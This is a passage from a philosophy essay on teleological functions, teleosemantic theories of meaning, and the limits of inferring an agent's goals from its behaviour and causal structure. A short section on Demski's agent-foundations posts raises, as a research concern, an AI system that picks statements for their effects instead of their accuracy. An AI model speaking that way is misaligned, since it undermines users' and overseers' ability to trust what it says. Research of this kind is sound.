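A third group of philosophers looks for a choice of end in the organism itself. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published an influential version of this organisational account in 2009. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain it with the heart. Living things need a constant flow of energy to stay intact, and they use it to rebuild their own parts. The liver, lungs and blood vessels can maintain themselves only if the heart pumps, and the heart depends on them in turn. Its function is what the rest of the body relies on it to do:

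```
heart ──→ pumping ──→ supply to the organs ──→ upkeep of the body
  ↑                                                   │
  └───────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

No other organ relies on the sound of the heartbeat, so no arrow leads from the sound back to the heart. We can also use the account to judge how fast the heart should beat, since the other organs need more blood during a run than during sleep.

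Adding times to the variables removes the loop:

```
heart on Monday ──→ pumping on Monday ──→ upkeep ──→ heart on Tuesday
       └──────────→ sound on Monday
```

If an experimenter stopped the heart's pumping on Monday, there would be no living heart on Tuesday, but muffling its sound would make no difference. Barandiaran and Rama present the account as resting on present organisation instead of history. Once the nodes are dated, however, the account also explains Tuesday's heart by an earlier event, Monday's pumping. This history is short and belongs to one body, whereas a selection graph follows a lineage.

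Once the loop is drawn as a chain, it no longer looks special, because Koons's fast-flowing channel gives the same kind of chain. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a riverbed, which deepens as water flows through it, and say that a habit on its own is more like a parasite than a subject. They require a web of parts that produce and depend on one another. A graph can show those dependencies as ordinary arrows, but it can't determine how many are enough.

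The salmon are also a difficult case for this account, because their reproductive organs contribute to the death of the body that maintains them. A defender could treat parents and offspring as one continuing organisation. The graph would then span generations, as a selection graph does.

### Four hard cases

The accounts agree about a healthy heart in an ordinary animal. They disagree when the heart's history and its present abilities come apart:

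| Does the part have the function? | Selected effects | Causal role | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart too diseased to pump | yes | no | yes, if the body still relies on it |
| Ostrich wings, for flying | yes, unless only recent selection counts | no | no |
| First stronger heart, for its extra pumping | no | yes | yes, if the body relies on the extra flow |
| Heart of an accidental duplicate | no | yes | yes |

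In a present-day graph of an animal with a failed heart, no arrow leads from the heart to pumping, so someone who had only that graph would have no reason to connect the two. The selection graph still has that arrow because it includes the animal's ancestors. Their hearts pumped, so they survived and passed on the genes that built this heart. Disease doesn't change this explanation of why the animal has a heart, so the heart still has the function of pumping, even though it is failing to perform it.

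Millikan regards the possibility of defects as the main argument for looking at history. Hearts, can openers and mating displays are all types that we define by function, and members of any such type can be defective. We can't define the function by what typical members do, because a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Her derived functions cover parts that were malformed from the start. If a device that normally makes working parts produces a malformed one in bad conditions, that part still has the function the device was meant to give it.

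Paul Sheldon Davies argues that historical accounts can't allow for malfunction. The worry is that a heart may belong to the type that selection favoured only if it has the ability that selection favoured, so a heart that can't pump wouldn't belong to that type. Sullivan-Bissett (2016) defends historical accounts against him in *Malfunction defended*. If descent determines what counts as a heart, as it does for Millikan, the worry seems to lose its force, because a sick heart also descends from working ones.

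Cummins's definition requires that a part be able to perform its function, so a heart that can't pump doesn't have pumping as its function. He allows that people do say an artefact has a function it can't perform, such as preventing accidents, but he sets designers' intentions aside when discussing science. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, replies that physiologists need a notion of normal function to explain how bodies operate. She argues that selected functions can serve this purpose even though a function that lies in the past doesn't itself move blood.

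The organisational account works well for a weak heart because the graph still contains the arrows from blood supply to the liver and lungs, which we can use to work out how much blood the heart should deliver. The account gives a less clear answer if surgeons connect an artificial pump. The organs then rely on the pump, so the diseased heart seems to have lost its function, whereas on the historical account it still has one.

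Vestigial organs pose the opposite problem, because history can give a function to something that is no longer useful. Suppose stronger pumping ceased to matter after five generations, when 54 per cent of the population carried the variant. The share would stay there, and past pumping would still explain why it was 54 per cent and not 10. By the same reasoning, ostriches' wings would still be for flying. A common reply is to count only recent selection, but the unrolled graph has no natural cut-off for what counts as recent. Cummins's account avoids this difficulty, because ostriches don't fly and so there is no flight to explain. He adds that if pigeons lived where flying merely wasted energy, their wings would still have the function of enabling flight as long as the pigeons flew.

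The first animal with the stronger heart has no ancestors whose hearts pumped that hard, so the extra pumping isn't yet a selected effect, however much good it does. Critics also object that the theory can't give functions to things that first appear during an organism's life. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, replies that they overlook Millikan's derived functions. An antibody against a virus that has never existed before can have the function of binding to it, because the immune system has the function of making antibodies to fit whatever invades. This reply doesn't apply to the first stronger heart, because no mechanism has the function of producing that mutation. Defenders of the theory therefore have to accept that a new trait's benefit comes a generation or so before its function.

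Millikan's own hardest case is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you that forms by chance from drifting particles. Its heart pumps, and any intervention on it would have the same result as the same intervention on yours. Yet she holds that the duplicate's heart and eyes have no function, and neither does its scratching when it itches. No part of the duplicate could count as defective, because none was ever supposed to do anything.

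Many people find this absurd. Millikan compares them to people who mistake fool's gold for gold. She says her definition is a theory of what functions are, like the theory that water is H₂O, and not a description of how people use the word. She gives the same reply to the objection that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, without having heard of natural selection. Neander also supports the historical account, but thinks it is a mistake to defend it by giving up on the analysis of concepts.

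On the historical account, functions could appear as soon as the duplicate had children. Their hearts would be copies of a heart that had kept a parent alive by pumping, so on Millikan's definition, pumping could be what they are for.

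## Can what a signal means be explained by what the signal is for?

When a gardener waters in June, the August growth doesn't exist yet and can't cause the watering, so a causal graph needs a node for the gardener's desire for it. If the seed is dead, the graph also needs a node for the gardener's false belief that it will sprout. Anyone who draws these nodes needs to explain what makes their labels correct, which means explaining how a brain state can be about growth and how it can be about something that isn't so.

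On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the state that cats usually cause, so on this theory the state means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person was right. The theory makes mistakes impossible, because anything that causes the state becomes part of its meaning.

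Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain what a representation means by the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Most of its defenders rely on selected-effect functions, which something can have even when it fails to perform them. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and a brain state can likewise have the function of registering cats even when only paper is present. The theories differ over which function determines the meaning.

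### A state recruited for what it indicates

Fred Dretske starts from indication, where a state R indicates a condition C if, given R and normal background conditions, the probability of C is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring it, but not if squirrels ring it too. R can't indicate C when C is absent, so indication alone doesn't allow for error. Dretske therefore adds a function that R acquires through learning or evolution.

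Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the idea with a rat in a cage. Pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on. A state of the rat's brain, C, occurs whenever the light is on, but at first it has no effect on the rat's paw. When the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, it gets food, and over many trials C comes to cause pressing. Training gives C this control because C indicates the light. From then on, according to Dretske, C has the function of indicating the light and therefore represents it, so C is false if it occurs when the light is off.

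The question "Why did the rat press the lever?" now has two answers. The *triggering cause* is the light, which set off C and then the movement. The *structuring cause* is whatever connected C to pressing rather than to some other movement. Lockery and Stich describe a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The temperature triggers the opening through a thermostat, and the structuring cause is that someone wired the thermostat to the door, perhaps to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

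Mechanism variables, the nodes that stand for the rules behind ordinary variables, give a natural way to draw this:

```
ordinary variables:    light ──→ C ──────────→ pressing ──→ food
rules behind them:               detection     control      feeding

arrows between rules:  detection ──→ control
                       feeding ────→ control
```

(The drawing omits an arrow from light to food.) A triggering cause is the value of an ordinary variable, such as the light being on this morning, while a structuring cause changes a rule. If an experimenter made C occur at random throughout training, C would not indicate when pressing brings food, and it would not come to control the paw. If the experimenter made C random only after training, the rat would press in the dark, at least until it learned not to. So what C means depends on how the control rule arose, and two rats with the same rule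 today could differ in what their states represent.

The strict definition of indication requires C to correlate with the light without exception while the rat is learning, and Jerry Fodor doubted that real learning or evolution often meets this standard. Dretske worried more about how to decide what a signal has the function of indicating. His example was ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's field and so steer the bacteria down, away from oxygen that would harm them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The signal is then false if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, and selection favoured them for indicating the sediment by indicating the field.

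In 1986 Dretske argued that an animal's states have a definite meaning only if it can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing, because then no fixed list of nearby signs could replace the distant thing as the thing the state means. Barry Loewer replied that the list becomes fixed when the animal dies. Dretske later stopped requiring such learning for a state to have content at all, which leaves the problem unsolved for inborn senses. Godfrey-Smith (1992) concludes in *Indication and adaptation* that this combination of correlation and function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory.

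### What is the frog's signal about?

Frogs dart out their tongues at anything small, dark and moving. In the ponds where they evolved, such things were mostly flies:

```
fly ──→ dark moving shape ──→ signal ──→ snap ──→ food ──→ survival
 │                                                 ↑
 └─────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it. The frog has made a mistake if the signal in its brain means "fly" or "food", but if the signal means "something small, dark and moving", the frog was right and was just unlucky that the pellet wasn't food.

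Cutting links in the graph separated the heart's pumping from its sound, but it doesn't settle what the frog's signal means. The frog's ancestors would have starved if dark shapes had not set off the signal, or if flies had not been nourishing. Every node lies on the path that selection favoured. Fodor concluded that functions, and so contents, are indeterminate. The usual reply appeals to Sober's notion of selection *for*, but both the shape and the food made a causal difference. A theory of meaning therefore needs a further rule for picking a node.

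Ruth Millikan explains a signal's meaning through its user, which she calls the consumer. She considers the past occasions when using the signal helped that kind of user survive and spread, and asks what the signal had to correspond to for the use to succeed in the normal way. The frog's prey-catching system fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where they snapped, so the signal means that there is food there. The user can also be another animal, as when a beaver slaps the water with its tail and its neighbours dive. Unlike Dretske, Millikan doesn't require the signal to be reliable. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same analysis to vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The snake call can mean "snake" even if most snake calls are false alarms, provided the monkeys' response helped them when there was a snake.

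Millikan's rule may include too much in a signal's meaning. Eating a fly helped an ancestral frog only if the fly carried no disease and no crow was waiting nearby, but it is implausible that a frog thinks "healthy fly, no crow". Paul Pietroski raises a different objection with imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. By Millikan's rule, the state means "fewer snorf this way", although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this consequence. The flag example doesn't refute her, because it only shows what triggers the state, which nobody disputes. But it does show that her interpretation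 is a poor guide to what a kimu will do next.

On Karen Neander's rule, a signal means what its producer was selected to respond to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nourishment, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. So the signal means "something small, dark and moving", and the frog represents the pellet correctly. A brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand does misrepresent it. Neander argues that this reading also suits the science of vision, in which animals register visible features before hidden ones.

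The frog's eye also responds to the light that a fly reflects, so Neander has to explain why the signal isn't about light. She adds that selection favoured responding to the light as a means to responding to the fly, not the reverse. A means-ends relation thus helps to fix what the signal is about. This needn't be circular, because the relation comes from the order of causes during selection, not from anything the frog wants. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a thought about tomorrow can't have been caused by tomorrow. Neander offers the rule only for perception, so it can't directly explain how the gardener thinks in June about August. Explaining that would require showing how such thoughts are built from simpler ones.

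In Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a system has a task function if it reliably reaches some outcome in varied circumstances and a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised that behaviour. An inner state represents whatever it relates to in a way that explains the system's success at the task. A review of the book mentions another stabilising process, in which a behaviour helps the creature to persist, as when earthworms make the soil more suitable for themselves by burrowing. The account probably favours prey as what the frog's signal represents, because the signal's connection with prey explains how frogs feed themselves. Frances Egan objects that the account has an unrecognised pragmatic element and that contents explain nothing in it, and Shea has replied in print.

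| Account | What the frog's signal is about | Is a frog that snaps at a pellet mistaken? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | nothing definite, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect flies | no definite answer |
| Millikan | food | yes |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | no |
| Shea | probably prey | probably |

Papineau thinks there may be no right answer for an animal without separate beliefs and desires, and that this isn't a problem. That seems reasonable for frogs, but the gardener's case needs an answer.

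In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, Mendelovici (2016) objects to teleosemantic theories in general. Suppose every member of a species sees all distances as shorter than they are, and always has. According to these theories, the state that helped their ancestors jump ten metres means "ten metres", so the animals see distances correctly. Teleosemantics makes occasional error possible by ruling out some kinds of constant error. Marc Artiga agrees that it has this consequence but doesn't regard the consequence as a fault.

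### Meaning in a game with two states

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis published a model of signalling that makes some of this exact. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, recall one of Lewis's examples, Paul Revere's lantern code: one if by land, two if by sea. A sender sees which way the troops are coming but can only hang up lanterns. A receiver sees only the lanterns and chooses what to guard. Suppose both routes are equally likely and both players get these payoffs:

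| | Guard the road | Guard the shore |
|---|---|---|
| Troops come by land | 1 | 0 |
| Troops come by sea | 0 | 1 |

If the sender follows the code and the receiver acts on it, both always get a payoff of 1, and either would do worse if they alone changed their rule. The opposite code, two if by land, would work equally well. Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally, but Brian Skyrms showed that natural selection or simple learning can take the place of reasoning.

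Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, distinguish two kinds of content that a signal M can have. Its *informational content* is the list of probabilities P(S | M), one for each state S. Its *functional content* measures how much each state helps to keep the players' rules in place, and exists only if some selection process maintains those rules. One first works out a baseline, the average payoff each player would get if the receiver ignored the signals and always took the best single action. When the receiver has one response to M, the weight of state S is then

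P(S | M) × (payoff in S − baseline)

with the smaller of the two players' gains in the bracket, and a weight of 0 unless both players gain. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

Without lanterns, the receiver would be right half the time, so the baseline is 0.5. For one lantern, the weight of "by land" is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the weight of "by sea" is 0. Dividing the weights by their total gives a functional content of (1, 0), so one lantern means that the troops are coming by land. The informational content is also (1, 0). But if the receiver always guarded the wrong place, the informational content would stay the same and the signal would have no functional content.

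The two also come apart when a sender can profit from a false signal. In another of their games, a male displays to a female, who decides whether to mate. The male's payoff comes first:

| | Mate | Don't mate |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The display costs a high-quality male 0.25 and a low-quality male 0.5. Suppose that a quarter of the males are of high quality. In one equilibrium, every high-quality male displays, a third of the low-quality males display, and females accept half of the males that display and none of those that don't. Out of 100 males, 25 high-quality and 25 low-quality ones display, so a female who mates with a displaying male gets 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. Her average is 1, the same as she would get by refusing. A low-quality male gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 by displaying and 1 by not displaying, so neither he nor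 the female can do better by changing.

The informational content of the display is (0.5, 0.5), which rules out neither quality, so the display can't be false by this measure. For the functional content, both baselines are 1, because a female who ignored displays would do best never to mate. When a high-quality male displays, the female gets 1.5 on average and the male gets 1.25 after subtracting what he loses by displaying, so both gain. When a low-quality male displays, the female gets 0.5 on average, so she loses. The functional content is therefore (1, 0), which means the display signifies "high quality" and half of all displays are false.

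This is much like a quantitative version of Millikan's treatment of false alarms. Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* argues that Skyrms's measure, which uses only changes in probability, can't account for misrepresentation, and proposes a repair. Functional content depends on the baseline, however. In some games with costly signals, both players can settle into an equilibrium that leaves them worse off than no signalling, so their signals have no functional content even though the receiver acts on them. Shea and colleagues suggest a more local baseline for such cases but leave the matter open.

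### Representing an end

One lantern could mean "they are coming by land" or "guard the road", and the payoffs fit both readings equally well. Many defenders of teleosemantics think that simple signals describe and command at once. Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that this claim, combined with the core of teleosemantics, implies that every representation is of this kind. That would be awkward for a graph of the gardener, which needs separate nodes for how the gardener believes the garden to be and how the gardener wants it to be.

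Papineau separates them by starting with desires. A desire is for the effect that led selection to favour the ability to form it. A belief is true when the action it leads to would satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and a belief together lead someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because only then would going there satisfy the desire.

This gives ends a place in the theory, but only ends with the right history. People want sex without wanting babies, though selection favoured the desire because it led to babies. A desire for rain tomorrow doesn't bring rain. Some desires are also new, such as the encyclopedia's example of wishing to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. Papineau can say that a new desire gets its content from concepts that older desires have already made meaningful, but then he has to explain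 why "there is food in the fridge" doesn't get its content in the same way. Millikan would appeal to learning, since a mechanism that selection favoured for learning about kinds of thing can give a new concept a function of its own. The gardener's desire for tomatoes presumably needs some such account, because humans didn't evolve to want tomatoes in particular.

### Maps that someone draws to fit

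Abram Demski brought these ideas into agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that studies what agents are, in the post *Teleosemantics!* (2023). Demski drops the emphasis on biology and says a symbol means whatever some process optimised it to reflect accurately. On this account, a map is about a territory and not the reverse, although each carries the same amount of information about the other, because the mapmaker makes them match by changing the map.

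The same idea helps distinguish the gardener's two nodes. In noting that the bed is dry, the gardener picks words to fit the bed, whereas watering makes the bed fit the gardener's plan to have it wet. Demski discusses only the first direction of fit, and the second would need its own definition.

Lies are hard to explain this way, because a liar doesn't choose words for their accuracy, yet someone who says that the sun is green today has still said something about the sun. Demski's later *Teleosemantics & Swampman* answers that a whole society works to keep words matched to things, by correcting misuse and discouraging lies, and that this effort determines what the liar's words mean. Demski cares about the question because checking whether an AI system is honest requires knowing what its statements and internal states mean. A system that picked every statement only for its consequences might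 never optimise one for accuracy, and its statements would then lack this kind of meaning. Demski doubts this conclusion, since an agent with other goals can still adopt accuracy as a subgoal.

A harder case is the accidental duplicate of a person, which philosophers call Swampman. On the usual teleosemantic theories, the duplicate's thoughts aren't about anything, even though the original person's friends would notice no difference. Demski was willing to count these thoughts as meaningful, because we can predict them well by treating them as optimised to fit the world. James Diacoumis replied that this abandons teleosemantics, since no process actually optimised them.

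Demski's response separates being *historically* optimised, which requires an actual process in the past, from being *structurally* optimised, which requires only that the hypothesis of optimisation predicts well. On the structural reading, Swampman has thoughts, but gas particles that happen to spell out "1+1=2" somewhere in the universe also mean something. On the historical reading, the gas means nothing, and neither do Swampman's first thoughts, though its brain would soon start adjusting them to its surroundings. Demski regards this as a choice more than a dilemma. The structural reading also has another problem. If two hypotheses about what a state is optimised for predict equally well, the frog's problem returns, and the state's past can't decide between them.

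Diacoumis proposes keeping Millikan's producers and consumers but no longer requiring a history of selection. The gas has no mechanism that produces its "message" for a user, while Swampman has a complete set of eyes, brain and muscles connected in the usual way. Diacoumis concedes that without past selection to single out one consumer, several might fit the same producer.

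## What prevents means and ends from being read off causal structure?

Several goals can fit the same behaviour, even when an observer has seen all of it. Means and ends are also difficult to identify because a system that pursues a goal well can make the causes it uses hard to detect, and because a modeller's choice of variables can change which outcome looks like the goal.

### Many goals fit one behaviour

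*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal at all. Suppose the gardener waters on dry days and stays at home on wet ones. All of these pairs produce that policy:

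| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Growth is worth 10 and carrying the can costs 3 | picks the best action |
| Growth costs 10 and carrying the can is worth 3 | picks the worst action |
| Watering on dry days and staying at home on wet days are worth 1, and nothing else has any value | picks the best action |
| Nothing has any value | waters on dry days and stays at home on wet ones, whatever the reward |

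The gardener in the second row hates tomatoes and is perfectly bad at avoiding them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last three rows, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The second row differs from the first by only two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long. The last two rows contain little beyond the policy itself, which every pair has to contain in some form, so their programs are close to the shortest possible.

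A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to include their biases. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the empty explanations over the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the reversed and empty pairs for any reasonable programming language, but argue only informally that realistic pairs are more complex.

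Watching the agent in more environments helps if we know that it always chooses the best action. If we don't, we still can't tell the first two rows apart. If growth were guaranteed, the tomato lover would stop watering to avoid carrying the can, and the tomato hater would stop because stopping would now be the worst choice. They would also respond identically to every other intervention.

This matters less for means and ends than it might seem. Both gardeners water when watering produces growth and stop when it doesn't, so growth explains the watering in both cases, and it seems reasonable to call growth the end of the whole system. Ordinary mistakes are a more serious problem. Someone who waters tomatoes in waterlogged soil may want them to grow and misjudge the soil, or may just want to get out of the house. An experimenter could point this out, but a gardener who kept watering might be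 either stubborn or uninterested in tomatoes.

To decide between such explanations, we need assumptions about what people are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think people share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. The discovery procedure of Kenton and colleagues also depends on a normative assumption, namely that agents always choose the best policy.

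### What an agent's choices reveal

If we assume that an agent chooses well, its responses to interventions can reveal the causal structure of its environment, as Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

For example, suppose a gardener decides each night whether to pack a raincoat for the next day. Carrying it lowers utility by 1 and getting soaked lowers it by 5, so the gardener should pack it if the chance of rain is above 1/5. An experimenter who controls the weather announces that tomorrow's weather will follow its usual course with probability q and will otherwise be dry. If the gardener starts packing the coat when q passes 0.5, the usual chance of rain must be 0.4, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

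The experimenter then moves the barometer's needle to "low", and the gardener still switches at 0.5. But when the experimenter lowers the air pressure itself, the gardener switches at 0.25, so the chance of rain must have risen to 0.8. The experimenter has learned that air pressure affects rain and the needle doesn't, just by checking whether the coat is in the bag.

According to the theorem, the best policies under all such mixtures of interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much utility varies but not its average. If the agent's choices are slightly suboptimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack some weak arrows.

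This procedure recovers a causal model but not a goal, because the calculation takes as given how bad the gardener finds carrying a coat (1) and getting soaked (5). The experimenter could try to measure this ratio by using a die to decide whether it rains and finding the odds at which the gardener starts packing the coat. But someone who minds a soaking only twice as much as carrying a coat, and who exaggerates small risks, might switch at the same odds, so the experimenter again has to assume that the gardener chooses well.

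The theorem is also limited to decisions that don't affect utility by changing the environment. It covers packing a coat, which doesn't change the weather, but not watering, which changes the soil. It therefore excludes every case in which an agent uses one variable as a means of influencing another. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, because the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs.

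In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that do change their environment. They give the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues. Suppose a robot has to make 20 moves on the mouse's ice, going back to the middle each time, and it slips on a quarter of its moves. Given a choice between slipping at most 4 times and slipping more than 4 times, a competent robot will choose more than 4, which has a 59 per cent chance. If the limit is 5, it will choose at most 5, which has a 62 per cent chance. We can infer from this switch that the robot slips about 5 times in 20.

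In general, suppose an agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action leads to some next state with probability P, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 with 100 steps and 0.02 with 1,000. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need to have learned these probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the estimates were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

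Here too, the experimenter supplies the goal. Richens and colleagues describe their method as the missing complement to planning, which derives behaviour from a model and a goal, and reward inference, which derives a goal from behaviour and a model. Their method derives a model from behaviour and a goal.

The recovered model can also fail to identify which variables are means. Suppose the gardener inspects the bed once a week, and wet soil and new seedlings tend to appear in the same week. The same probabilities could fit an arrow from wet soil to seedlings or from seedlings to wet soil, but wet soil could be a means to getting seedlings only if the first arrow is correct.

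Some economists have tried to recover an agent's beliefs about causes, which may be wrong. Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, imagine a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug that reduces plaque in the brain. The doctor wants patients to avoid Alzheimer's disease and has these records, which also cover another brain abnormality, tangles:

| | Healthy patients |
|---|---|
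| No plaque, no tangles | 18 of 30 |
| Plaque, no tangles | 7 of 10 |
| No plaque, tangles | 2 of 10 |
| Plaque, tangles | 9 of 30 |

Two doctors with the same goal and the same data can disagree about whether to prescribe the drug because they have different causal graphs. One thinks that plaque causes tangles, and so compares everyone with plaque to everyone without it. Of those with plaque, 40 per cent are healthy, compared with 50 per cent of those without, so this doctor will prescribe the drug. The other thinks that tangles come first and affect both plaque and health, and so compares patients with the same tangles. In both tangle groups, the share of healthy patients is 10 percentage points higher among those with plaque, so this doctor won't prescribe it.

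Ellis and Thysen prove that a person's choices across many datasets reveal which outcome the person cares about, the simplest routes by which the person thinks an action affects it, and which variables the person adjusts for, as the second doctor adjusts for tangles. This could help with the gardener who waters dead seed, because the recovered graph can contain an arrow where the real world has no causal link. But the proof assumes that people most often choose what they expect to be best and that they want more of the outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann say that assumptions like these can't be learned from behaviour.

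*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) shows that if a person's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, they yield a causal model, probabilities for the background factors and a utility function. This method recovers a goal, but it requires the person's preferences as input. Someone who only observes behaviour has to assume that it reflects such preferences.

### Good control hides causes

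Many methods of causal discovery use correlations instead of interventions, and these can go wrong when something in the system is pursuing a goal. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows this for control systems, which keep a variable near a set value despite outside disturbances. Cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a steady speed on hills. It measures the car's speed but not the slope:

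```
slope ──→ speed ←──→ engine force
```

Suppose the driver sets it to 100 km/h and the car goes up a hill. In invented units:

| Part of the road | Pull of the slope | Extra engine force | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Getting steeper | about 5 | about 5 | 99.9 |
| Steady climb | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Levelling off | about 5 | about 5 | 100.1 |

Engine force follows the slope almost exactly, although no sensor measures the slope. Without an extra force of about 5, the car would slow down. Yet force and speed are uncorrelated, because that extra force occurs with a slightly low speed when the road gets steeper and a slightly high speed when it levels off.

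Kennaway found the same pattern in a simulation of a simple control system. The system's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, because it opposed the disturbance, and 0.002 with the variable it controlled.

The reason is that this kind of controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the error. If F is the engine force and k is a constant, then dF/dt = k(100 − speed). Apart from its sign, the correlation between force and speed is therefore the correlation between force and its own rate of change. If the force is the same at the end of a drive as at the start, then

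∫ F (dF/dt) dt = ½(F_end² − F_start²) = 0

and the correlation is exactly zero, however many hills there are and whatever the value of k.

Many discovery methods assume that variables are uncorrelated only when the structure of the causal graph requires it, an assumption called faithfulness. Its usual defence is that two influences would cancel exactly only by coincidence. In the car, however, the influences of slope and force on speed cancel because the controller adjusts the force until they do. A program that assumed faithfulness would connect slope with force and leave speed unconnected to either. Its graph would therefore leave out the role of speed as the end, which explains why slope and force are correlated.

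Interventions can solve the problem, but collecting more data of the same kind doesn't. A mechanic who locks the throttle will see the car slow down on hills, and one who moves the throttle by hand on a flat road will see the speed change. Intervening on speed itself is harder. The controller cancels a gentle push as it would any other disturbance, and a push too strong to cancel prevents the system from working normally.

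The psychologist William Powers based a test on this resistance. The experimenter applies a disturbance that should change some variable. If the variable hardly changes and something else changes to oppose the disturbance, a control system is probably at work. For instance, if someone hitches a trailer to the car, the speed stays near 100 and the engine force rises, which suggests that speed is the end and force is the means.

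The test also distinguishes the cruise control from the marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl. Kennaway points out that a steady push holds the marble away from the bottom, whereas this kind of controller cancels a steady disturbance completely. But the test can fail if the disturbance is too strong or too fast for the system to handle, or if the experimenter measures the wrong variable. For example, a candle beside a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat controls the temperature at its own position.

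Kennaway also argues that a controller has to sense the variable it controls but doesn't need a model of its environment. This seems to contradict Richens and Everitt, who conclude that robust agents must have learned one, but they consider different tasks. The cruise control can correct its errors as it goes, so it can handle a hill without a model of hills. The gardener has to pack in advance for tomorrow's weather, and must choose well after every announced change.

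### Leaving out the goal

The cruise control's goal stays in the graph even if its correlations vanish, but a modeller can also leave a goal out of the graph. If the mouse's graph doesn't include the cheese, the discovery procedure of Kenton and colleagues labels the mouse's position as its goal. Likewise, if the gardener's graph stops at wet soil, the procedure labels wet soil as a goal.

This happens because the procedure only tests cutting links to effects that the graph shows. If growth isn't in the graph, the procedure never cuts the link from wet soil to growth, and the gardener keeps responding to whatever affects the soil. If the graph leaves out a decision, the procedure makes a similar mistake and labels the decision's immediate effects as decisions.

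Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include whatever an agent might influence or value, and to use only variables that they know how to measure and change. This helps, but it doesn't tell modellers when to stop adding variables. Growth, for example, may itself be a means to having tomatoes to eat.

However, the error seems to be mainly that of mistaking a means for an end. Adding growth to the graph can show that wet soil is only a means. But if the gardener already ignores wet soil once its known effects are cut, adding more effects shouldn't turn it into an end. A goal label is therefore best read as "valued for itself or for something not in the graph". Anscombe's question "What for?" has the same limit, since an interviewer who stops asking too early will also mistake a means for an end.

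### The thermostat and its designer

The answer also depends on where the modeller draws the boundary of the agent. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Since the thermostat doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have wired it the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore counts as an agent.

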